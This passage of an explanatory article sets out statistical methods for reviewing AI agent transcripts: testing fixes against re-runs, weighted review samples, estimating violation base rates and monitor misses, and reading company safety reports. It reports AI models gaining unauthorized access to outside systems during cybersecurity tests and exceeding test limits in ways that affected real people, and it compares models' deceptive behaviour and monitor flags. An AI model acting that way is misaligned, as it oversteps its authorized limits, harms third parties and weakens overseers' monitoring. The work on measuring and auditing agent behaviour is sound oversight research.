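Claude's count fell by 44 in a simple before-and-after comparison. But it fell by 17 in a re-run where the researchers changed nothing, so the new instructions may explain the other 27. GPT-5.6's count hardly changed in the re-run, and the new instructions were followed by a drop of 31 or 32, depending on the baseline. The reduction relative to the re-run was statistically significant for both models.

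Whether regression to the mean explains all 17 depends on how the researchers chose the 288 questions. They reduced 3,495 recorded sessions to 1,512 distinct questions and fixed the subset of 288 before the experiment, but they don't say how they chose it. They warn that comparing the new version with the "selection baseline" would exaggerate the improvement, which suggests that selection played some part. However, about half of Claude's first answers contained no clarifying question, so the researchers can't have chosen only questions on which that run showed the problem.

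Chance could also explain much of the 17. In these experiments, re-running an unchanged version altered roughly a quarter of individual responses. Suppose 73 of the 288 answers switched between asking and not asking, and each switch was equally likely to go either way. A net change of 17 or more in either direction would then happen about 6% of the time. Selection may therefore account for none, some or all of the 17, and the experiment can't separate its effect from other variation between runs. This uncertainty doesn't affect the estimate of 27, because the researchers had chosen the questions before both the re-run and the test of the new version.

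The re-run still doesn't show which part of the new instructions mattered. Some answers that should have stayed the same also changed, and Jiang and colleagues say they would need a placebo, meaning an edit to the instructions that shouldn't affect clarifying questions. While improving their diagnostic software, they had found that an edit that didn't change a prompt's meaning altered 9 of 171 diagnoses in one trial and 11 in another. Only two cases changed in both trials, so the researchers couldn't simply remove the unstable ones.

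They did use a placebo in another experiment, on questions about AI coding tools that the assistant's documents didn't cover. A measure of how many relevant facts the assistant's answers used rose from 0.070 to 0.202 when they gave it a new page about the tools. With the placebo, an unrelated page of the same length, the measure was 0.060.

The new instructions also led to more answers that should have asked which computer the user meant but didn't. Compared with the re-run, the number rose from 4 to 9 with Claude and from 17 to 24 with GPT-5.6. A team that re-tests only the episodes that went wrong before would probably miss this increase, because many of the new mistakes will be in episodes that used to be fine.

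### When trying again works as well as a fix

*Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether common repair methods do better than another attempt. Three multi-agent systems were each given 200 web tasks, and 536 of the 600 runs failed. Each method then had up to three new attempts at every failed run. Having the system reflect on its failed answer succeeded in 23 cases, and adding a second agent as a critic succeeded in 20. Starting again with no information about the failure succeeded in 37. Without the restarts for comparison, the researchers might have credited reflection with 23 repairs.

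Some of the successes weren't really repairs. In one task, the system had to find how often it had snowed on New Year's Eve in Chicago from 2014 to 2023. It never found the weather records, but on a plain restart it gave the accepted answer of 30%, with a note that it was relying on general historical patterns.

The researchers also repeated 54 successful runs three times each, and 85 of the 162 new attempts failed, even with the models' randomness set to zero. Successes changed outcome much more often than failures did when repeated, because these systems usually failed. A team that re-tests only failures will see some of them succeed but won't learn how many successes would fail on a re-test.

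Repairs can still work. When Luan and colleagues had the system restart from a suspicious step with advice about what had gone wrong there, it succeeded in 108 of the 536 cases with a single attempt. It succeeded in 20 when it restarted from a random step without advice.

People can also credit a fix for solving a problem that went away by itself. In *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026) recorded mistakes that coding agents had made while working on a personal collection of documents, along with the rule or automatic check added after each one. The study recreated five of these situations, each three times with the fix and three times without. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a current model, completed four of the tasks, and in three of them the old mistake didn't occur with or without the fix. In the fourth, the mistake was failing to update counts in the documentation, and it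 occurred in all three runs without the check and in neither of the two completed runs with it.

Three runs are very few, since a mistake that happens 63% of the time has a 5% chance of not appearing in any of them. The original incidents also involved different models, and the recreated tasks may have lacked whatever triggered the mistakes. But more runs would be quick and inexpensive, since all 30 sessions took ten minutes in total and cost about $3.55.

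### Making a fair comparison

The most direct remedy is to re-run the unchanged agent, which Jiang and colleagues call "the one people skip". In the invented example, the team would run both the old and new agents on the 300 orders, preferably on the same days in case the tools or the underlying model change. If the old agent breaks the rule 200 times and the new one 90 times, the fix has prevented just over half of the violations on these orders. If the old agent also breaks it about 90 times, the fix has probably done nothing.

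With this control, extreme episodes are a very efficient way to test a fix. Suppose the fix halves the violation rate. On ordinary traffic, where the rate would drop from 0.5% to 0.25%, the team would need about 9,400 episodes from each version for an 80% chance of detecting the change. On orders where the old agent breaks the rule 30% of the time, the team would need only about 120 from each. The result applies only to that kind of order, so the team should also run both versions on some random orders to look for new mistakes.

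If re-running orders is impractical, a team can randomly assign new customers to the old or new version, so that neither version tends to get more of the difficult ones. The team can also focus on customers with a history of problems, as long as it picks them before randomly assigning them. Both groups will regress by about the same amount, so the difference between them is still a fair estimate of the effect. Barnett and colleagues recommend random assignment for this reason, and also suggest adjusting the final comparison for each person's first measurement (analysis of covariance).

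A fresh random sample also avoids the problem. The team compares the base rate before and after the fix, using the weighted estimates described earlier and leaving out the episodes that prompted the fix. This comparison is weaker than random assignment because the orders may also have changed. For example, a month with fewer late deliveries could look like an improvement in the agent.

Fresh data matter even more when a team tries several fixes and keeps the best one. Suppose a team tests ten instructions on 100 tasks each, but all ten are useless and the agent succeeds at half its tasks with any of them. The best of the ten will score about 58% on average. If the team tests that instruction again, its expected score is 50%. *Repairs for Whom?* (2026), a study of how to choose repairs for failed agents, therefore measures each chosen repair only on runs that weren't used to choose it.

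Repeated scoring before selection attacks the noise itself, and Barnett and colleagues recommend this too. The average of m independent measurements has a reliability of

mρ / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If the reliability ρ is 0.6 for one measurement, it is 0.75 for the average of two and 0.86 for the average of four. The expected fall for the top 1% shrinks from 1.07 standard deviations to 0.67 and 0.38, respectively. How much averaging helps depends on what the team repeats. Suppose 60% of the variation in scores comes from the order, 21% from the agent's behavior on the day and 19% from the monitor. Scoring the same transcripts repeatedly can remove only the monitor's share, so the reliability can't exceed 60/81, or 0.74. To get above that limit, the team has to let the agent handle each order again.

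A team can check its whole procedure, whichever remedy it chooses, by comparing the old agent with itself. *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* recommends that before using a release test, a team find out whether it raises false alarms when nothing has changed and how large a decline must be for the test to catch it.

### Why the worst episodes can't rank agents

When teams compare agents by their worst episodes, the result depends heavily on how many episodes each agent has completed. Galton noticed the same effect in families. He wrote that gifted parents are more likely to have gifted children, but that the most able child of one gifted couple will probably be less able than the most able child from a very large number of ordinary couples.

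Suppose two agents have exactly the same normal distribution of monitor scores. The chance that all *n* of an agent's scores are below x is Φ(x)ⁿ, where Φ(x) is the share of the distribution below x. The highest score to expect therefore rises with *n*:

| Episodes completed | Expected highest score, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 |
| 100,000 | 4.38 |
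| 1,000,000 | 4.86 |

If one agent has completed 1,000 episodes and an equally good one has completed 100,000, the busier agent has a 99% chance of having the worst episode because it has 99% of the episodes. Even a clearly better agent can lose this comparison. If the busier agent's scores were all one standard deviation lower, its worst episode would still have an expected score of 3.38, slightly above the other agent's 3.24, even though each of its episodes would be only about one fortieth as likely to score above 3.

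Comparing a fixed number of top-scoring episodes from each agent has the same flaw. The 1,000 highest scores average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean if they come from 100,000 episodes, but 1.75 if they come from 10,000. The team could instead compare the top 1% of each agent's episodes, or draw an equal number of episodes at random from each agent before looking for the worst.

Comparing two agents by their worst episodes is fair if both have completed the same number of episodes, but it isn't very informative. Suppose each agent has completed 1,000 episodes and one scores 0.2 standard deviations worse on average. The worse agent will have the worst episode only about two thirds of the time, whereas comparing the two averages will almost always identify it. The worst episode is still relevant to a company that wants to know which agent is more likely to cause its next disaster. An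 agent that handles more traffic has more chances for something to go wrong, but that isn't a reason to replace it.

Agents may also handle different kinds of work. Suppose two agents each break the rule in 0.2% of simple orders and 0.8% of complicated ones. If complicated orders are 10% of the first agent's work and 50% of the second's, their overall rates will be 0.26% and 0.5%. The second agent will look almost twice as bad, although both are equally likely to break the rule on the same kind of order.

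Giving both agents the same tasks solves this unless the team picks tasks that one of them has failed. Suppose agent A has a 50% chance of failing each task in one tenth of the pool, agent B has the same chance in a different tenth, and neither fails elsewhere. Both fail 5% of tasks overall. If the team collects A's failures and runs both agents on them, A will fail about half and B none. Rerunning A keeps bad luck in the first run from counting against it, but every task still comes from the tenth that A is prone to fail.

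AI companies face this problem when they compare new models with old ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) includes a set of difficult conversations built around cases that its existing models handled badly, and OpenAI cautions that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. OpenAI still used this kind of test in an August 2026 update for GPT-5.6. Such a set helps check whether old problems persist, but a new model could do better on it just by having different weaknesses.

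To compare GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5 from the same starting points, OpenAI took records of its staff's work with coding agents, cut each one off partway through, and had both models continue from there. A monitor rated the severity of any misbehavior from 0 to 4. GPT-5.5 misbehaved slightly more often in several categories, though nearly always at low severity. Both models reached level 3 in 0.01% of cases and neither reached level 4, so someone who looked only at the worst cases would have seen no difference between them.

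*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* tests a similar method across four releases of OpenAI models, using past conversations to estimate how often a new model will misbehave. In OpenAI's tests on ordinary ChatGPT conversations, the old model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, misbehaved at different rates in its original answers and in simulated answers to the same conversations, so it is safer to compare the new model's simulated answers with the old model's simulated answers. On that basis, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT 5.5*, judged the two models' deceptive behavior to be roughly the same overall, with some kinds more common in the new model and others less.

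In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehavior as an earlier model, Sol, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Counting flags across a large common set of tasks is much better than comparing each model's worst episode. But if the monitor flags a smaller share of one model's misbehavior, that model will get fewer flags without behaving any better. Reviewers should therefore also read a random sample of unflagged episodes from both models.

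## Building and reporting a review sample

A team can read its agent's worst episodes and measure how often the agent misbehaves with the same 400 reviews, as long as most of the reviews go to ordinary episodes and the team records how it chose each one. In the invented example, it could divide the reviews like this:

| Group | Episodes | Reviewed | Weight | Violations found | Violations represented |
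|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 40 highest scores | 40 | 40 | 1 | 30 | 30 |
| Other flagged episodes | 960 | 60 | 16 | 17 | 272 |
| Unflagged episodes | 99,000 | 300 | 330 | 1 | 330 |
| Total | 100,000 | 400 | | 48 | 632 |

The team reads every episode in the first group and a random sample from each of the other two. Each reviewed episode is weighted by the size of its group divided by the number of episodes reviewed in that group. Violations make up 12% of the reviewed episodes (48 of 400), but the weighted estimate of the base rate is 0.63% (632 in 100,000).

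### What each group is for

The 40 highest-scoring episodes give the team its most blatant violations, which it can use to judge how bad the agent's behavior gets and to start on a fix. They also count toward the base rate, because each had a 100% chance of selection. A top-score queue can't produce a base rate by itself, but it can be part of a plan that does, as long as every other episode also has some chance of selection. Including the queue increases the standard error only slightly, to about 0.26 percentage points, compared with 0.25 for the best possible division of 400 reviews between flagged and unflagged episodes.

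If the team also wants to read the 20 largest refunds, it should make them a separate group with a weight of 1 and remove them from the other groups before the draw. Otherwise, the same episode could count twice.

The 60 random flagged episodes show what the monitor's flags are usually like. In the top 40, 75% of the flags were right. Including the other flagged episodes, with their weights, lowers the estimate to 302 violations per 1,000 flagged episodes, or about 30%. The less blatant violations in the random sample may also have different causes from the famous ones.

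Only the 300 unflagged episodes can reveal what the monitor misses. They also show reviewers how the agent normally behaves, and the 299 harmless ones can serve as controls. More than 99% of all harmless episodes are unflagged, so these 299 are very close to a random sample of harmless episodes. As with any controls, the team should exclude from both groups any episodes with no refund decision.

Finding enough cases is harder. Suppose that 120 of the 299 controls had a tool error, as did 18 of the 30 violations in the top group and 10 of the 17 in the second. The weighted odds ratio then depends almost entirely on the one unflagged violation, which stands for 330 others:

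| Violations compared with the 299 controls | Odds ratio for tool errors |
|---|---|
| Flagged violations only | 2.1 |
| All violations, if the unflagged one had a tool error | 6.1 |
| All violations, if it did not | 0.6 |

It is safer to report the first figure and say that it describes only the violations the monitor catches. Even then, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.9 to 5, and the figure will be too high if tool errors make the monitor more likely to flag a violation. These 400 reviews can suggest a cause, but the team would need to read more of the flagged episodes to test it.

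The plan is also too small to show whether a fix worked. If the team repeated it a month later, the difference between the two estimates would have a standard error of about 0.35 percentage points, but halving the base rate would lower it by only 0.25 points. Re-running the orders behind the violations with both the old and the new agent would be a much better test.

### Reporting an estimate that rests on one episode

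More than half of the estimate of 632 violations comes from one unflagged episode. Without it, the estimate would be 302 violations, or 0.30%, and the monitor would appear to catch every violation instead of 48% of them. For this agent, a random draw of 300 unflagged episodes would contain no violations 55% of the time, one 33% of the time, and more than one 12% of the time.

The usual formula gives a 95% confidence interval from just below zero to 1.3%. The lower end is impossible, since the team has already confirmed 48 violations. An exact binomial calculation works better for the unflagged group. One violation in 300 is consistent with a rate from 0.008% to 1.8% in that group, so the base rate could be from about 0.3% to 2.1%.

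Dobi and colleagues describe how Pinterest's system checks for this problem. It measures how strongly each item influences the result and marks estimates that depend on a few heavily weighted violations. It also uses a *bootstrap*, which repeatedly draws new samples from the existing one and recalculates the estimate each time. In the invented example, about 37% of these new samples would leave out the unflagged violation and give an estimate of around 0.3%, which shows how heavily the original estimate depends on that violation. But the bootstrap can only reuse the one violation the team found, so the upper end of its range, about 1.3%, would be too low.

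A second person should also check the unflagged violation. If reviewers wrongly label one in 1,000 harmless episodes as violations, about a third of the apparent violations in the unflagged group will be mistakes.

Dobi and colleagues also give a standard correction for labeling errors, the Rogan–Gladen formula:

corrected rate = (measured rate − f) / (r − f)

where *r* is again the share of violations that reviewers recognize and *f* the share of harmless episodes that they mislabel. If *r* is 90% and *f* is 0.1%, the estimate of 0.63% becomes 0.59%. Pinterest's rule of thumb is to apply the correction once *f* reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. A small team will seldom know *f* well enough, because measuring an error rate of 0.1% takes thousands of harmless episodes. Rechecking the few violations that matter most is more practical.

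A fair summary would be, "We estimate that 0.63% of episodes break the refund rule, with a 95% range of about 0.3% to 2.1%. More than half of this estimate comes from one unflagged episode, which two people checked. Without it, the estimate would be 0.30%." The 12% doesn't belong in the headline, because the team could have made it almost any number by choosing a different mix of episodes.

The team shouldn't drop the unflagged violation as an outlier, or draw another 300 episodes and report whichever result it prefers. If it needs a more precise answer, it can add 1,200 random unflagged episodes to the first 300. Each of the 1,500 would then have a weight of 66, so one violation more or less would change the estimated base rate by 0.07 percentage points. The team should set the number of extra reviews in advance, because stopping when the estimate looks right will bias it.

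### The steps in order

The order of the work matters because some mistakes can't be corrected later. A team that forgot to weight its results can still do so only if it recorded each episode's chance of being selected.

| Step | What it guards against | Sign that a team skipped it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the question | Changing the definition of a violation to suit the results | The definition differs between the start and end of the report |
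| 2. Freeze the list of episodes | Missing whole groups of episodes | There is no total, or the total keeps changing |
| 3. Record selection chances | Results that nobody can weight | The report gives the number of episodes reviewed but not the number in each group |
| 4. Draw at random | Reviewers picking the interesting episodes | Nobody can repeat the draw |
| 5. Hide scores and outcomes | Reviewers agreeing with the monitor, or judging by hindsight | Reviewers' notes mention the score |
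| 6. Review | Reading flagged episodes more carefully than others | Reviewers spent far less time on unflagged episodes of similar length |
| 7. Weight | Mistaking the reading pile for the agent's normal behavior | The headline rate is violations divided by episodes read |
| 8. Compare | Taking a common feature for a cause | The report lists what failures share, with no figures for ordinary episodes |
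| 9. Re-run | Crediting a fix with a change that would have happened anyway | Only the new version was tested on the old failures |

Reviewers usually need to read some episodes before they can settle on a question. Dubois and colleagues recommend starting with a broad question, exploring the logs, and then narrowing the question to something reviewers can measure. For example, "Why did the agent fail on a coding challenge?" could become "Are task failures due to missing tools?", which reviewers can check by looking for error messages such as "command not found". But the episodes that suggested an explanation are bound to fit it, so reviewers need different episodes to test it. The refund team could explore last month's episodes and draw its 400 from this month's.

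The list of episodes is easy to get wrong, because the results don't show when a group is missing. In July 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The company had scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search had missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. The company noticed this in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR, and found a fourth incident in the missed set.

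Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude reviewed. The review found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Widening the search made sense because no weighting can correct for episodes that were never on the list. The result still depended on the first scan flagging the right transcripts, and reading a random sample of the other 472 million could check this.

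Teams also deliberately remove episodes from the list. In their worked example, Dubois and colleagues remove empty and incomplete runs, which is reasonable for measuring how well an agent performs a task. But with the refund agent, this could remove a run that crashed just after issuing a forbidden refund. The team should decide what to exclude before it sees any results, and report how many episodes each exclusion removed.

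A growing list of flagged episodes can make an agent appear to get worse. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes expanding the company's after-the-fact monitoring to most other forms of internal agent use. Such an expansion is likely to produce more flags even if the agents' behavior doesn't change. A team comparing two months should therefore include only the kinds of use it monitored in both.

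For each episode in the sample, the team should save its group, its chance of selection and any characteristics that might matter later, such as the customer's city. Pinterest stores similar details so that it can use one daily sample to make separate estimates for different countries or ages of content. With only 400 reviews, such breakdowns can be very misleading. Suppose the refund agent works in ten equally busy cities and the flagged violations are spread evenly across them. The city with the one unflagged violation will have an estimated rate of 3.6%, while the other nine will each have 0.3%.

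Dubois and colleagues advise hiding the monitor's output and the researchers' expected results from raters. They also recommend that researchers who check their own monitors read in random order. The refund team should shuffle all 400 episodes together, so that reviewers don't start with the 40 worst and judge everything else against them.

Ending each transcript just before the refund decision hides the outcome, but reviewers need to see that decision to judge whether it broke the rule. They can solve this by reading each episode in two passes. In the first, they see the shortened transcript and record any tool errors, urgent instructions or exposed credentials. In the second, they see the rest and decide whether the agent broke the rule, without changing their earlier answers. The team can check how well this worked by asking reviewers after the first pass to guess which episodes the monitor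 had flagged. If they are often right, the transcripts themselves probably reveal which episodes were flagged.

### Showing extreme episodes to other people

The 40 highest-scoring episodes will probably reach people who took no part in the review, such as managers deciding whether to keep the agent running. Each episode should come with the exact rule that selected it and the base rate. For example, an episode could be labeled "This is one of the 40 highest-scoring episodes out of 100,000. Of those 40, 30 were violations. Among all episodes, we estimate that about 6 in 1,000 are violations, but the true number could be anywhere from 3 to 21 in 1,000."

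The team should then ask about severity and frequency separately, first how much harm this episode did and then how many of the next 1,000 episodes are likely to contain a violation. A question like "How worried are you about this agent?" mixes the two. One manager may be very worried because the refund was enormous, and another because they think it happens every day. The first concern might call for a limit on the size of refunds, and the second for taking the agent out of service until someone fixes it. A manager who answers "300" to the frequency question has not understood the base rate, and the team can correct the misunderstanding before anyone makes a decision.

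Anthropic took a similar approach to a real incident. The UK AI Security Institute had given Claude Mythos 5 a hacking challenge with internet access and without the usual cybersecurity safeguards. In some runs, the model went beyond the limits of the test and affected real people and organizations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines one of these transcripts in depth and discusses eight others separately, but it also reports that there were nine such runs out of 43.

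The main transcript therefore shows what the model did, and the total shows how often something similar happened: in 21% of runs. Because there were so few runs, the 95% confidence interval is wide, at about 11% to 35%. The figure also applies only to this test and is weak evidence of how often the model would behave this way with its safeguards on.

Only some of this advice has direct experimental support. The best-supported part is stating the exact selection rule, which helped the Valencia students but was not enough for many of Enke's participants.

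The recommendations to put the base rate beside each episode and to ask about severity and frequency separately are inferences. The closest evidence for the first is the hint about card colors that helped Fiedler and Plessner's coaches. The second would be easy to test by giving two groups of managers the same episodes and asking only one group the separate questions.

The experiment with anesthesiologists supports hiding outcomes, but it didn't test the two-pass review. The mathematics of random sampling justifies weighting, so weighting doesn't need experimental support.

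### Reading a report built on chosen examples

People outside a company usually see only the examples the company publishes. These can make a system look better than it is, whereas a queue of top-scoring episodes makes it look worse.

Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026) in redacted form, with a long appendix on how the company monitors its own use of its models. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR read the internal version for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Misalignment here means that a model has aims its developers did not intend. The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one, which led the reviewers to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

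The withheld examples did not overturn Anthropic's main conclusion. The reviewers' best guess was still that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low, though mainly because the models had limited capabilities rather than because of the safeguards. The examples will matter more as models become more capable, because the case for low risk will then have to rely more on safeguards such as monitoring. The public evidence about those safeguards was too favorable.

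A company may have good reasons to withhold an example. For instance, a detailed account of how someone or something got past its monitoring could help others do the same. But if the examples that remain are the more reassuring ones, readers who treat them as typical will be too optimistic, whatever the company's motive.

The reviewers also saw only selected evidence, because Jurkovic and colleagues based their review solely on what Anthropic had included in the internal report. Anthropic had the right to redact their review or veto its publication. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's checks. But if a company can veto unfavorable reviews, the published ones may be more favorable than the rest.

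The number of transcripts searched matters as much as the examples, and it has to count the relevant transcripts. Anthropic's four cybersecurity incidents, divided by the 481 million transcripts in its final search, come to one per 120 million. Its first search found three incidents in 141,000 transcripts, or one per 47,000. That rate is about 2,600 times as high, mostly because the first search covered only tests in which Claude might have reached the internet, while the final search also included a huge number of other transcripts. Neither rate predicts how often Claude would cause such incidents in ordinary use, but one per 47,000 is closer to the risk in that kind of test.

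Readers of a report that presents selected episodes should look for the number of episodes that could have contained the behavior, the rule for choosing the examples, and a random sample of the episodes that nobody flagged. Without these, the examples don't show how often the behavior happens. Readers should also look for a statement of what was left out and whether that affected the conclusions.

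METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where the report notes it. Readers who trust METR on this can assume that the conclusions rest on the published evidence and the redactions the report notes.

Readers have much less evidence to assess in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster.

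METR secured the right to disclose that redactions had taken place and whether its findings depended on them, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is far better than not disclosing the redactions, because readers can see where the gaps are. But METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers can't check whether they would have interpreted it the same way, so they have to rely on METR's judgment for conclusions based on that evidence.
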